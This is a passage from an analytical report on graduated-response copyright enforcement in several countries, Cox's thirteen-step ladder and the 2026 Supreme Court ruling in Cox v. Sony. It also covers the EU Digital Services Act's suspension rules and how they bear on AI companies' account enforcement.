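Rogers later told Parliament that it was sending about 2.4 million notices a year, more than eleven times as many as in 2010. Piracy had not necessarily grown that much, because rights holders can automate their notices and providers aren't allowed to charge them for forwarding, as Managing IP's *Canadian Supreme Court rules ISPs can charge some costs* explains.

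Some senders used the system to demand settlement payments from subscribers, although no court had found that the subscribers had done anything wrong. A representative of TekSavvy, a smaller provider, told a Canadian House of Commons committee that some notices intimidated subscribers and did not even mention Canadian law. Several providers, including Rogers and Bell, agreed that the law should forbid settlement demands, and Parliament banned them in notices at the end of 2018.

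A demand for money might deter some people more than a polite notice. But it also makes a real warning look like a scam, which gives people a reason to ignore the next one. People could also have reason to ignore AI companies' real warnings if criminals send fake ones that ask for a payment or a password.

Rights holders have continued to test what they can send through the system. In 2025 the Federal Court of Appeal ruled that providers did not have to forward the legal notices for a lawsuit that the film company Voltage Pictures wanted to bring against a large group of subscribers together, according to Sookman, in *Copyright notice and notice*. IIPA (2026), an alliance of American film, music and publishing associations, calls the system "wholly ineffective".

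### New Zealand: a fee for every notice

New Zealand's first attempt, in 2008, would have required internet providers to cut off repeat infringers. After protests about its breadth and the lack of a fair hearing, the government withdrew it and later passed a milder law, the *Copyright (Infringing File Sharing) Amendment Act 2011*. The Act lets a rights holder have a provider send a subscriber up to three notices. After the third, the rights holder can ask the Copyright Tribunal to order the subscriber to pay up to NZ$15,000. The Act also provides for suspending internet accounts, but only if the government activates that power.

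The subscriber can challenge a notice, but the rights holder decides whether to accept the challenge. If it refuses, the subscriber has to wait until the case reaches the tribunal. Sutton (2015), in *Public Law Ramifications of the Copyright (Infringing File Sharing) Amendment Act 2011*, questions whether the technical information behind a claim can be correct at all.

In New Zealand, each notice costs the rights holder up to NZ$25. The government reviewed this fee in 2012, and the commerce minister explained the outcome in *Copyright (Infringing File Sharing) Regulations*. Internet providers were losing money because staff processed notices by hand, which cost Vodafone NZ$30.50 per notice and Telecom NZ$104. Vodafone estimated that its cost would fall to about NZ$19 at 5,000 notices a month, but the NZ$25 fee kept rights holders from sending that many.

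The recording industry's association, RIANZ, said it would send 5,000 notices a month if the fee fell to NZ$2, which it thought would reach 5% of peer-to-peer users a year. The film industry refused to take part unless the fee fell to a matter of cents.

The fee also made it very unlikely that any one person would get a notice. By the end of April 2012 RIANZ had sent 2,766 notices, and it estimated that more than 700,000 people in the country used peer-to-peer networks each month. Even if every notice went to a different person, only about one user in 250 received one. Some users were doing nothing illegal, so the odds for infringers were somewhat higher, but still low.

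The minister kept the fee at NZ$25, partly because file sharing had fallen substantially in the first six months, which he took as a sign that the fee had not stopped the law from working. But the law took effect in September 2011, and providers did not start processing notices until November. RIANZ saw a noticeable decline in September, when press coverage peaked, and credited most of the fall to publicity. If RIANZ was right, the fall is not evidence of whether NZ$25 was too much. Similarly, in France, music sales rose long before the first notice.

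The best measurements come from a University of Waikato study, *Measuring the impact of the copyright amendment act on New Zealand* (Alcock and Nelson, 2012), which recorded the traffic of home users at one internet provider before the law took effect, shortly afterwards and several months later. By January 2012, peer-to-peer downloads had fallen to less than half their earlier volume, and the number of people using peer-to-peer software had roughly halved within a year. A small group of users generated more of the kinds of traffic that can hide file sharing. Some of them may have been renting a "seedbox", a computer abroad that shares files for them and then sends them the files over an ordinary connection.

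In *File sharing law*, the columnist Clark (2012) read the Waikato research as showing little net change, with downloaders simply shifting tactics. But traffic that could hide file sharing grew much less than peer-to-peer use fell, so these shifts probably explain only part of the fall. Some people may also have moved to streaming sites, which the law doesn't cover.

The researchers repeated their measurements in September 2012. Peer-to-peer traffic had recovered a little but was still well below its earlier level. Encrypted web traffic had grown enormously, and they thought seedboxes were probably the reason. This is hard to confirm because ordinary websites use the same encryption.

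The tribunal decided its first case in January 2013 and had decided thirteen by that August, all brought by RIANZ. The amount it added as a deterrent ranged from nothing to NZ$600. It added nothing in three cases where people explained why they couldn't or shouldn't have to pay. It refused to award RIANZ the full cost of the notices because it thought the first ones had an educational effect. Bringing a case cost at least NZ$275 (three notices and a NZ$200 claim fee), before any legal work.

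Rights holders in New Zealand seem to have stopped requesting notices in late 2015, the year of the last tribunal claim, according to the *Review of the Copyright Act 1994*, which the country's business ministry (MBIE) published in 2018. Rights holders complained about the fee, small awards and mistakes by providers that made notices invalid.

The submissions to MBIE's *Review of the Copyright Act 1994* give other explanations. Streaming had made the law less relevant, and VPNs could hide users. One case had taken 329 days, so there was little to publicise while people still remembered the law. Delay made no difference to the drivers in Říčany, but it may matter more for general deterrence, because other people learn of the penalty only when the tribunal announces it.

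### South Korea: suspensions at the state's request

South Korea's scheme, which began in July 2009, is the closest of the five to the bans that AI companies impose. It could in principle cut off internet access, but at least in its first year it suspended accounts on online services such as file-hosting sites, and people were free to open an account elsewhere.

South Korea's culture minister can order a suspension after three warnings. A first suspension lasts less than a month, a second lasts one to three months, and a third lasts three to six. Alternatively, the Korea Copyright Commission can recommend a suspension for repeated infringement. The law doesn't require warnings before a recommendation, but an internal commission rule does. Services can ignore the recommendations, but in the first year they followed 99.94% of them. That figure measures companies' compliance, not whether users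 stopped sharing files, though people sometimes cite it as a sign of success.

By the end of 2012, when South Korea had more than 40 million internet users, the state had issued 468,446 warnings, takedown notices and suspensions. This official total does not show how many different people received a warning, how many repeated the violation, or how many opened an account with another service.

The IFPI, the international recording industry's trade body, credits the scheme and other enforcement measures with reviving the Korean music market, which grew by 65% between 2007 and 2011. Two of those four years came before the scheme started. South Korea had also introduced several other measures against piracy, and Korean pop music was becoming popular abroad. The IFPI argued that the law had helped to make the music popular, but Giblin found that the IFPI gave no evidence for this.

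In March 2013 South Korea's National Human Rights Commission called for the repeal of the three-strikes law. It questioned whether the law was effective and warned that it could restrict people's right to culture and information. A dozen members of parliament introduced a bill to abolish the law around the same time.

### Britain: from penalties to educational emails

Britain's Digital Economy Act 2010 would have required the largest internet providers to notify subscribers whom rights holders accused of piracy. Subscribers reported three times within a year would have gone on an anonymous list. Rights holders could then have asked a court for their names and sued them. Penalties such as slower connections or temporary suspension could have followed only after the notice system had operated for at least a year. The government hoped to reduce piracy by 75%.

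No notices went out under the scheme, largely because of disputes over money. The draft rules made rights holders pay 75% of the providers' costs and the providers the rest. The estimated set-up costs were £5.8 million for the regulator and £7.6 million for the providers, which expected to pay more. Two providers challenged the law in court and won a small reduction in what they would have to pay. Rights holders did not have to use the system. The expected date of the first letters slipped from 2011 to 2014, and one observer in 2013 thought 2016 was more likely.

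In *America's Copyright Alert System is wound down*, Cooke (2017) reports that by January 2017 British providers were about to send "educational emails" to suspected file sharers. Britain was therefore starting with messages that were not backed by escalating penalties, in the same month that the American system, which had such penalties, closed.

The unused British law is a rough check on the French music study, which included Britain among its five comparison countries. If passing a law against piracy were enough to raise music sales, British sales should have risen after the 2010 act and narrowed the gap with France. The gap narrowed only slightly, if at all. But the British law was less threatening than the French one, and one country could not have changed the five-country average much.

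Threats might provoke defiance in some people, but the five schemes can't show whether friendly emails work better, because the schemes differed in much more than wording. The American alerts were educational at first, some Canadian notices demanded money, and New Zealand's had no standard form, so many were inaccurate or hard to understand.

None of the schemes appears to have randomly assigned subscribers to receive different versions of the notice. Doing so would have been cheap, and rights holders could have counted how often they detected subscribers in each group again.

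### How good the evidence is

No study of the five countries seems to have used a comparison group, as the study of French music sales did. The Waikato measurements come closest to a controlled study, because they recorded what people did instead of what they claimed to do. But they cover only one provider, and the researchers called the link with the law a correlation. The number of digital music services that RIANZ recognised doubled shortly after the law came in, so some people may have stopped pirating because they had better alternatives.

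The official counts are probably accurate, but they mostly cover the authorities' actions, such as warnings issued in South Korea or cases decided in New Zealand. Rogers' figures are only approximate, but they are more useful because they follow households from one notice to the next.

Industry statements are the hardest to check. The IFPI claimed that peer-to-peer use in New Zealand fell by 16% but gave no source. RIANZ put the fall at 18%. A film industry group reported that downloads of major American films fell from about 110,000 a month to between 40,000 and 60,000. These figures need not conflict with each other or with Waikato's, since some count people and others count films or traffic. Together they make it fairly likely that file sharing fell in late 2011, but not that the notices caused the fall.

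Giblin concludes that there is "extraordinarily thin" evidence that these schemes reduce infringement. She admits she may have missed some sources, but argues that the industry would have publicised any good results widely in English. Her argument is reasonable because industry organisations spent years lobbying for such laws.

*About that graduated response doesn't work paper*, a hostile reply from the Institute for Policy Innovation, an American think tank, questions her neutrality because she had opposed New Zealand's scheme in a paper a few months before she evaluated it. This is a reason to check her choice of evidence, but it doesn't supply the missing data.

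Her review has two limits. The American system was only six months old when she wrote it, and a lack of good studies can't show that the schemes failed, because nobody measured them well enough to detect a modest effect. If notices had cut piracy by 10%, neither the Korean totals nor the American statements would have revealed it.

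## Cox's thirteen-step ladder and the question of provider liability

Cox Communications, an internet provider with about 6 million customers in 18 US states, took part in the talks that led to the Copyright Alert System but decided not to join. Randy Cadenhead, who represented Cox in the talks, later testified that Cox's own ladder was better and that changing it would have been expensive. Outsiders know this ladder in unusual detail because music companies sued Cox twice, and the second case reached the US Supreme Court. *Joint Appendix Volume 1 of 2* and *Joint Appendix Volume 2 of 2*, which the two sides compiled for that case, contain staff manuals, internal emails, testimony and monthly counts of warnings.

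### The rules

Copyright owners sent Cox notices much like those in France, each reporting that someone had shared a particular song or film from one of Cox's IP addresses. Cox looked up the customer behind the address and followed its manual. The table shows the October 2012 version. Cox used "termination" to mean closing an account.

| Notice | What Cox did |
|---|---|
| 1st | Nothing, except to keep the complaint on file |
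| 2nd to 7th | Sent a warning email each time |
| 8th and 9th | Suspended internet access until the customer clicked an acknowledgement on a warning page |
| 10th and 11th | Suspended access until the customer phoned a support technician |
| 12th | Suspended access until the customer spoke to a specialist team, which warned that termination might follow |
| 13th | Suspended access and considered termination |

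The warning email included the copyright owner's complaint, with the title of the work and the time it was shared, and threatened suspension if more complaints arrived. Customers who disagreed had to contact the copyright owner, because Cox would not settle the dispute. One couple, aged 77 and 74, replied that they wouldn't know how to share music and asked for advice.

Cox ignored the first notice about a customer, which protected people whom a copyright owner had accused by mistake. But a customer who would have stopped after one email didn't receive one at that point.

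Cox's counting rules also slowed a customer's progress up the ladder. Cox counted at most one notice per customer per day and, according to the record companies, reset the count to zero six months after the first notice. Under that rule, if Cox received a notice about a household every four weeks, it would count seven in six months. It would ignore the first, send emails about the other six and then restart the count, so it would never suspend the household. A household would need about one notice a fortnight to reach the thirteenth step. Cox may have been stricter in practice, though. In March 2014 its staff discussed terminating a customer who drew about one complaint a month, which is hard to explain if the count restarted every six months.

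Cox's ladder used to be shorter. Under the 2008 manual, customers got a warning at the first notice and permanently lost their service at the tenth. By 2011, Cox took no action on the first notice and terminated service at the twelfth. The 2012 manual added a thirteenth step and replaced automatic termination with a review.

Customers moved up the ladder much faster if Cox had no email address for them. Under the 2011 manual, Cox suspended them at the second notice and terminated them at the sixth. Cox does not seem to have compared them with other customers. The comparison might have shown whether an early suspension works better than six emails, although the two groups probably differed in other ways.

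### What Cox did in practice

The yearly totals below add up the monthly figures that Cox gave the court in the first lawsuit.

| Year | Warnings | Suspensions | Terminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 295,068 | 53,887 | 275 |
| 2011 | 332,401 | 47,817 | 169 |
| 2012 | 242,812 | 34,713 | 57 |
| 2013 | 260,022 | 36,986 | 5 |
| 2014 | 340,092 | 37,826 | 28 |

Even the small numbers in the last column overstate how many people lost their service. The judge in the first lawsuit found that Cox would close an account, reopen it when the customer asked, and restart the count from zero. Jason Zabek, who ran the team that handled complaints, wrote in an email that this let Cox "collect a few extra weeks of payments". The judge also found that Cox stopped terminating repeat infringers from September 2012.

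Money was clearly one reason for Cox's leniency. In 2014 an employee predicted that a customer would "likely fail again" but gave him another chance, noting that he paid $317.63 a month. When a colleague complained in 2011 about a customer whom Cox had terminated and reconnected twice in a year, Zabek replied: "It is fine. We need the customers." Some decisions were kinder. One employee testified that Cox had sent a new router, already secured, to a family with a disabled child.

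In 2013 and 2014 Cox received at least 163,148 notices from the record companies alone and terminated at most 32 customers for breaking any of its rules. (The monthly figures in the table add up to 33, one more than Cox's later quarterly count.) Over the same two years it cut off 619,711 accounts for not paying their bills, according to Sony Music Entertainment's *Brief for Respondents* (2025), which sets out the record companies' case to the Supreme Court.

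Cox also limited how many notices it accepted from the record companies' representatives, to 200 a day in 2008, 400 from 2009 and up to 600 from 2013. It explained that its staff could handle only so many calls from customers, and it deleted any notices above the limit. It blocked Digital Rights Corp completely because Cox's lawyers considered the company's complaints "blackmail-styled". Digital Rights Corp sent another provider more than 50,000 notices in a single day, so some limit was probably reasonable. New Zealand instead dealt with the cost of processing notices by charging for each one.

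Most customers could not have known about the quota or that terminations had almost stopped, so the threat of termination could still have deterred those who believed it. After Cox gave up terminations in August 2012, it sent about 11% fewer warnings over the next twelve months than over the previous twelve. This gives no sign that customers became bolder, but the evidence is weak because the number of warnings also depended on how many notices copyright owners sent and how many Cox accepted.

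### Did the customers stop?

Lynne Weber, an expert witness for Cox, studied the roughly 57,000 accounts in the second lawsuit. Between February 2013 and November 2014, 49% of them drew only one notice from the record companies, 78% drew three or fewer, 87% five or fewer and 98% twelve or fewer. Cox Communications' *Brief for the Petitioners* called the ladder "extraordinarily effective" and credited suspensions with raising its success rate to 98%.

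As with the French notices, the ladder could look this successful without changing anyone's behaviour. If every customer ignored every message and had a 72% chance of drawing another notice each time, 98% of them would still have received no more than twelve notices (1 − 0.72¹²).

Cox's lawyers also went further than Weber, claiming that nearly half of the customers who received a warning email never drew another accusation. But Weber counted notices, and Cox sent no email about the first one. Many of the 49% probably heard nothing from Cox, so if they stopped, a warning wasn't the reason. Others did get an email, because an earlier notice or a complaint from a different copyright owner had already started their count.

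Weber's percentages also give a rough estimate of the chance that a customer would draw another notice. That chance was 51% after the first notice, averaged about 66% after the second and third, and averaged about 77% after the fourth through twelfth. A rise is expected, since casual file sharers drop out early and leave the persistent ones. The chance didn't fall noticeably in the later stages, where Cox replaced emails with suspensions, though it might have risen further without the suspensions. Weber's notices also don't match the steps exactly, because the ladder counted complaints from other copyright owners too.

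Cox suspended customers almost 75,000 times in 2013 and 2014. Some of these were repeat suspensions, and some customers had no email address and so never received the emailed warnings. But many people probably kept infringing well past the email stage.

Weber herself told the jury that the data were biased. They left out customers who received notices in 2012 and then stopped receiving them, which makes the ladder look less effective than it was. The data also make it look more effective, because a customer whose first notice came in November 2014 had almost no time to receive a second.

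Sony Music Entertainment and the other record companies objected to how Cox counted notices. A customer who set off a hundred notices in one day got one strike. By their estimate, Cox received about 5.8 million notices in two years, deleted roughly two thirds, and dealt with only 22% of those from the record industry's association. If a customer kept infringing and set off five more notices, and Cox had a 22% chance of counting each one, its records would show no further notices 29% of the time. The record companies accepted that most people stop after even one notice, but complained that Cox kept so many notices from reaching anyone.

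One account can also serve many people. Weber found 49 accounts with 100 or more complaints over three years, and only one belonged to a single-family home. Most belonged to businesses such as smaller internet providers, student housing and hotels. The account with the most complaints, 4,786, belonged to a regional provider with many customers of its own. Closing it would have cut off large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong. AI companies face the same difficulty with their business customers.

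Cox also argued that piracy was lower on its network than elsewhere. Its consultants had estimated that file sharing made up 21% of American internet traffic, while measurements on Cox's network in 2011 put it at 12.5%. The comparison mixes an estimate with a measurement, and it can't show whether Cox's network was any different before the ladder. Sony Music Entertainment gave 21% as the peak on Cox's own network, but the testimony describes it as a national figure.

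The two sides also disagreed about how often the notices were wrong. Cox called them "notoriously unreliable". The record companies replied that Cox's own technical expert had put the risk of error at around 1%, though at trial he disputed their account of his views. At that rate, about 1,600 of the 163,148 notices would have been mistaken.

### When a provider is liable for its customers' piracy

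American copyright owners can sue the person who copied their work and can sometimes hold someone else responsible for that copying, which lawyers call secondary liability. The copyright statute does not specify when secondary liability applies, so judges developed two main kinds. Contributory liability applies to those who knowingly help with an infringement, and vicarious liability to those who profit from one they could have stopped.

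In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, which had many lawful uses. In 2005 it found that Grokster, a company that had promoted its file-sharing software for piracy, could be liable. Cox, unlike either company, had kept serving particular customers after learning that they were infringing. Many lower courts followed a 1971 appeals court decision that made anyone who knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it liable.

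The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created a safe harbour for internet providers, which do not have to pay damages for their users' infringements if they meet certain conditions. Under section 512(i) of the copyright statute, a provider must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy for terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", and must tell its customers about it. The statute does not set a number of strikes. A provider that loses the safe harbour isn't automatically liable. Section 512(l) preserves its other defences, and the copyright owner still has to prove secondary liability.

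The music company BMG brought the first lawsuit, *BMG v. Cox*, in 2014. Before the trial, the judge ruled that Cox had no safe harbour, and the jury then awarded BMG $25 million. In 2018 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, agreed that Cox had no safe harbour because it had applied its rules so inconsistently that it had "essentially" no policy. Thirteen steps might have been acceptable if Cox had followed them. But the court overturned the award because the jury instructions had been too loose. Cox could be liable only if it knew about specific infringements or deliberately ignored them. The companies then settled.

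Sony and other music companies sued in July 2018 over 10,017 songs and recordings. They limited their claims to customers with at least three notices against them. Cox did not claim the safe harbour, because the earlier ruling covered the same period. In December 2019 the jury found Cox liable on both grounds and awarded $99,830.29 for each work, or $1 billion in total. Cox put the record companies' actual losses at $692,000.

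In February 2024 the Fourth Circuit rejected vicarious liability because customers paid Cox the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music. It upheld contributory liability, comparing Cox to someone who lends a friend a hammer knowing the friend will use it to break into a cash machine. Since the jury had not divided the $1 billion between the two grounds, the court ordered a new trial on damages.

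### The Supreme Court's answer

On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a company isn't liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe. The company must intend the infringement, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. The majority found that Cox had done neither.

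The ruling seems to end the older test of knowledge plus material contribution, as Ochoa (2026) points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. The Court had also declined to review the Fourth Circuit's decision on vicarious liability, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, so Cox's win on that point stands.

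Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that the evidence did not prove intent but thought that the majority had narrowed the law needlessly. She objected that providers could now sell a connection to every infringer "without lifting a finger", and that Cox was free to abandon its ladder. Congress had offered the safe harbour as a reward for acting against repeat infringers, but a provider that faces no liability does not need it. Cox's lawyer agreed at the hearing that the safe harbour would no longer "do anything at all", according to Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*.

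Thomas replied that the 1998 law "merely creates new defenses" and so can't make anyone liable. That answers the legal argument but not Sotomayor's point about incentives. IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026), which supports the ruling, responds that incentives against piracy remain and that internet providers are not copyright police. It also cites the US government's warning to the Court that broad liability would push providers to cut off lawful users because of accusations against an account.

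Cox's figures give Sotomayor some support. In the first eleven months of 2014, Cox terminated at most three customers a month. After BMG sued, it terminated 13 in December and 11 in each of the next two months. These numbers are small, and warnings had also risen, so more customers may have reached the last step. Still, the lawsuit may well have made Cox enforce its rules, though it is less clear that customers pirated less as a result. Cox took pride in having built its ladder voluntarily, but the safe harbour was already law when it wrote the manuals in evidence, so the ladder does not show what a provider would do without any threat of liability.

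In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, the law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026) think the majority misread earlier cases and stretched "intent" beyond its ordinary meaning, but they warn critics not to overlook the wider context.

### What the ruling means for AI companies

Suppose a user keeps asking a chatbot for the full lyrics of new songs and posts them on a website. The publisher complains to the AI company ten times, and the company does nothing. Before March 2026, the publisher could have argued that the company knew about this user and kept helping. Now, complaints and weak enforcement are no longer enough to make the company liable for the user's infringement.

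The US Congressional Research Service (2026) names AI companies among the businesses that copyright owners will generally find harder to hold liable for what their users do. Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent Is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability* predicts that many kinds of online service will claim the same protection by arguing that they have general uses. That argument would suit ordinary chatbots well, but not a tool built for piracy, such as the example in Fenwick's *Knew It But Didn’t Stop It* of a technology whose only purpose is to obtain new films without permission.

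AI companies can still face other copyright claims. Cox only carried files between its customers and other people, but a chatbot writes the lyrics itself, so a publisher could argue that the AI company did the copying. A ruling about helping someone else infringe does not cover that claim. Vicarious liability could also apply differently to an AI company. The Fourth Circuit relied on Cox's flat monthly fee, but many business customers pay AI companies by the amount of text the model produces. A company that earns more with each infringing request might find it harder to argue that it doesn't profit from infringement, although a court could still find the link too weak.

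The ruling interprets copyright law, so it also leaves open who is liable when a user plans violence, commits fraud or makes a weapon. Mondaq's *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox v. Sony Means* suggests that the ruling may bar claims of aiding and abetting, but in the context of secondary liability for copyright infringement. The Tumbler Ridge families argue that OpenAI should have called the police, and the Cox case did not concern a duty to warn a third party. OpenAI had also closed the account that its reviewers examined, whereas the record companies complained that Cox kept accounts open.

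The families' claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting comes closer to the arguments in the Cox case. Cox Communications relied partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because terrorists used their services. AI companies will probably cite both cases. The record companies replied that the *Taamneh* plaintiffs had not accused the social media companies of knowingly serving a particular terrorist. They also cited a 1943 Supreme Court decision upholding the conviction of a drug supplier that kept selling a doctor large amounts of morphine when it must have known he was distributing it illegally. Their argument failed for copyright, but a court might accept it if an AI company knew that a particular user was planning to hurt someone and its chatbot kept answering.

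## Who must warn, who judges and who pays

Cox decided which accusations against its customers to count, how many chances to give each customer and whom to cut off. AI companies have even more control, because they also write the rules, detect the violations and hear the appeals. Courts and lawmakers in Europe have set some limits on this kind of power, partly in disputes over graduated response.

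### The case against graduated response

An IP address identifies an internet connection, which several people may use. Suppose four students share a flat, one of them signed the internet contract, and each is equally likely to have downloaded a film illegally. The notice goes to the one who signed. She can pass the warning on, so it may still do some good, but a fine or a suspension would punish the wrong person three times out of four. Notices probably often reach someone who did nothing wrong, judging by how many people in the French survey secured their wifi after receiving one.

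Critics also object to who does the punishing. In 2010 Annemarie Bridy, an American law professor, described how copyright enforcement was moving out of the courts and into private agreements between copyright owners and internet providers. A year later the Australian legal scholars Nicolas Suzor and Brian Fitzgerald questioned whether it was legitimate to cut off people's internet access over accusations no court had tested. Under the American Copyright Alert System, for example, customers had to prove that enough of their alerts were wrong, whereas in court the burden of proof would have been on the accuser.

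Frank La Rue, the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, went further in 2011. He considered it disproportionate to cut people off from the internet for any reason, including copyright infringement, and urged governments to repeal laws that allowed it. His argument depends on how much people lose, since someone without internet access may be unable to apply for jobs or do homework. Losing a ChatGPT account matters much less while other chatbots are available.

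Warning systems also burden people who did nothing wrong. A suspension affects everyone in the household, and a provider that has to process notices can pass the expense on to all its customers. Who pays also affects how many notices are sent, as New Zealand's fee and Canada's free notices showed.

Copyright owners reply that the alternative was worse. Between 2003 and 2008 the American record industry took legal action against about 35,000 people, one of whom, Jammie Thomas-Rasset, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. Graduated response, which the law professor Peter Yu examined in 2010 as another way to enforce copyright, looks mild by comparison. Copyright owners can also argue that subscribers can find out who used their connection more easily than anyone else can, and that musicians who lose income have done nothing wrong either.

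Both sides have a point, because a warning needs much less justification than a penalty. An email sent on weak evidence does the recipient little harm and may tell a parent something useful. A penalty should require better evidence, and someone other than the accuser should weigh it first. French law ended up close to this position after seventeen years and rulings from three courts.

### What the courts allowed in France

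In May 2009 the French parliament passed a law that let the Hadopi agency itself suspend a household's internet access for between two months and a year. The Constitutional Council struck down this power in June. It held that freedom of communication, protected by the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, now includes access to online services, so only a judge could take that access away. The Council also objected that the law presumed guilt, since subscribers could escape the penalty only by proving that someone else had misused their connection. But it let the agency send warnings, as long as a court decided on any punishment.

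The ruling concerned a public authority and access to the whole internet, so it would not stop a French chatbot company from banning a customer.

The next dispute was about what the agency could learn about subscribers. To warn a subscriber, it has to match an IP address with a name, and it also sees which film or song the person shared. Several titles together might reveal someone's politics, religion or sexuality, though one reveals little. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and three other associations challenged the decree that allowed this matching. In 2021 the Conseil d'État asked the EU's top court whether a judge or an independent body had to approve the matching in advance.

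In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union let the agency look up names without approval under certain conditions. Internet providers must store names, IP addresses and other records strictly apart, so that nobody can combine them into a profile. The agency may use the data only to identify a suspect, and its staff may not follow what the person does online. An independent body must regularly check the system, including how reliably it detects violations. If the same person keeps infringing, a court or an independent body must approve any further matching of their name with the title of a work, and that decision can't be fully automated.

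La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) called the ruling disappointing because it allows mass, automated access to people's identities for "petty purposes" without a court's prior review. That is a fair description of the first two notices. But EDRi's *Hadopi law (2009–2026)* (2026) explains that the associations, after losing on the principle in 2024, won in France because French law did not meet the ruling's conditions.

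That French decision, the Conseil d’État's *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2026), came exactly two years after the European one. The culture minister argued that the four main internet providers already kept the data separate, but the judges pointed out that no law required this. The decree also let Arcom, Hadopi's successor, match a name with a title for a third time without outside approval. The minister asked for twelve months to fix these faults, but the court refused. Arcom can still send the first two notices, but in ordinary cases it may ask a provider for a name only if it has established that the provider stores the data properly.

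The government can write an approval step into a new decree, but this may not be enough to keep the third notice in use. According to the Conseil d'État's own summary, *Protecting copyright from piracy*, the reviewing body should refuse access when the evidence gives no grounds for suspecting serious crime. Failing to secure a connection is only a minor offence. If reviewers apply this standard strictly, most cases will end with the second notice, and the scheme will become a warning system much like Canada's.

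The title of La Quadrature du Net's *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026) implies that Hadopi has ended, but most people the agency contacted only ever received the first two notices. Prosecution is now unlikely, which could help researchers test whether the threat of a fine deterred people. If warned subscribers reoffend no more often than before, the threat probably wasn't what stopped them. The comparison would be weak, though, because many subscribers won't know that anything has changed.

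The ruling concerns a public agency's access to data that telecoms providers hold, so it does not cover AI companies. It is still odd that the French agency needs outside approval to link a name with a third film title, while OpenAI's reviewers can read a flagged conversation, which may reveal far more, without outside approval.

### The EU's rules on warning and suspending users

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 23 (Council of the EU, 2022) requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content", for a reasonable time and after a warning. An online platform is a service that stores what users provide and spreads it to the public, as a social network does. Content is manifestly illegal if a layperson can see that it is illegal without real analysis. By contrast, American internet providers have had little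 legal reason to cut off repeat infringers since the Supreme Court's decision in Cox.

The Act requires a platform to judge each case and sets no fixed number of strikes. The platform must consider at least how many illegal items the user posted in a given period, what share of all their posts these made up, how serious they were and, where it can tell, what the user intended. Suppose two people each posted ten pirated e-books in a month. One posted twelve items in total, so 83% were illegal. The other runs a second-hand bookshop's account and posted 4,000, so 0.25% were illegal, and she may well have listed the ten by mistake. Cox's ladder would have treated two such customers alike. If the ten items were child abuse images, their seriousness would probably decide the case whatever the share.

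Platforms have to describe their suspension policy in their terms, with examples of what they take into account and how long suspensions last. That helps honest users more than a vague reference to "repeated violations", although a determined abuser could use the examples to stay just below the limit.

The Act also penalises careless accusers. A platform must warn people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices, then stop processing their notices for a time. Trusted flaggers, organisations whose notices get priority, can lose that status if they send too many inaccurate ones. Cox had no such rules to follow when it blocked Digital Rights Corp.

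| Article | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Explain the rules and enforce them proportionately | All intermediaries |
| 17 | Give reasons for suspending or closing an account | Hosting services, which store what users provide |
| 18 | Tell the authorities about suspected threats to life or safety | Hosting services |
| 20 and 21 | Offer free complaints and outside dispute settlement | Online platforms, except small ones |
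| 23 | Warn, then suspend, users who frequently post manifestly illegal content | Online platforms, except small ones |

Under Article 17, the company must tell the user which facts it relied on, whether software detected the content or made the decision, which law or contract term the user broke, and how to challenge the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision on the complaint to software alone.

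If the complaint fails, the user can take the dispute to an independent body of their choice, certified by a national regulator. The body normally has to decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases, and its decision is not binding. This process is too slow for someone suspended for two weeks but could be worthwhile for someone who has permanently lost an account. Users can also go to court at any stage.

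A user who takes an account closure to an outside dispute body pays little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays all the fees. If the platform wins, it still can't recover its own costs unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. Suppose a platform closes 100,000 accounts, 2% of the owners dispute the closure, and the body charges the platform €100 a case. The platform owes €200,000, however many of the closures were right. This gives it a reason to avoid careless closures, but also to give in to a guilty user when a dispute costs more than the account is worth.

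If Sherman's theory of defiance is right, giving users reasons and a real hearing should also make sanctions work better. Nobody seems to have tested this on users of platforms covered by the Act.

These rights have two gaps. First, a warning alone imposes no restriction, so it does not entitle the user to reasons or a complaint under Articles 17 and 20, although the Act's introductory notes call for reasons in a warning that precedes a suspension under Article 23. Second, companies can skip the warning by enforcing their own terms, because Article 23 leaves them free to take other measures against misuse. OpenAI reported that all the moderation it undertook on its own initiative in 2024 was based on its own terms.

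### Which parts of ChatGPT and Claude the Act covers

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission announced in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

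The designation does not make Article 23 apply to ChatGPT, because that article binds only platforms. The Commission classed Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users publish content for others to see, but it classed ChatGPT as a search engine. A search engine of this size instead has to assess and reduce the wider risks its service creates, starting in January 2027.

It is also unclear how far the designation extends beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat, often without searching the web. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not settled this.

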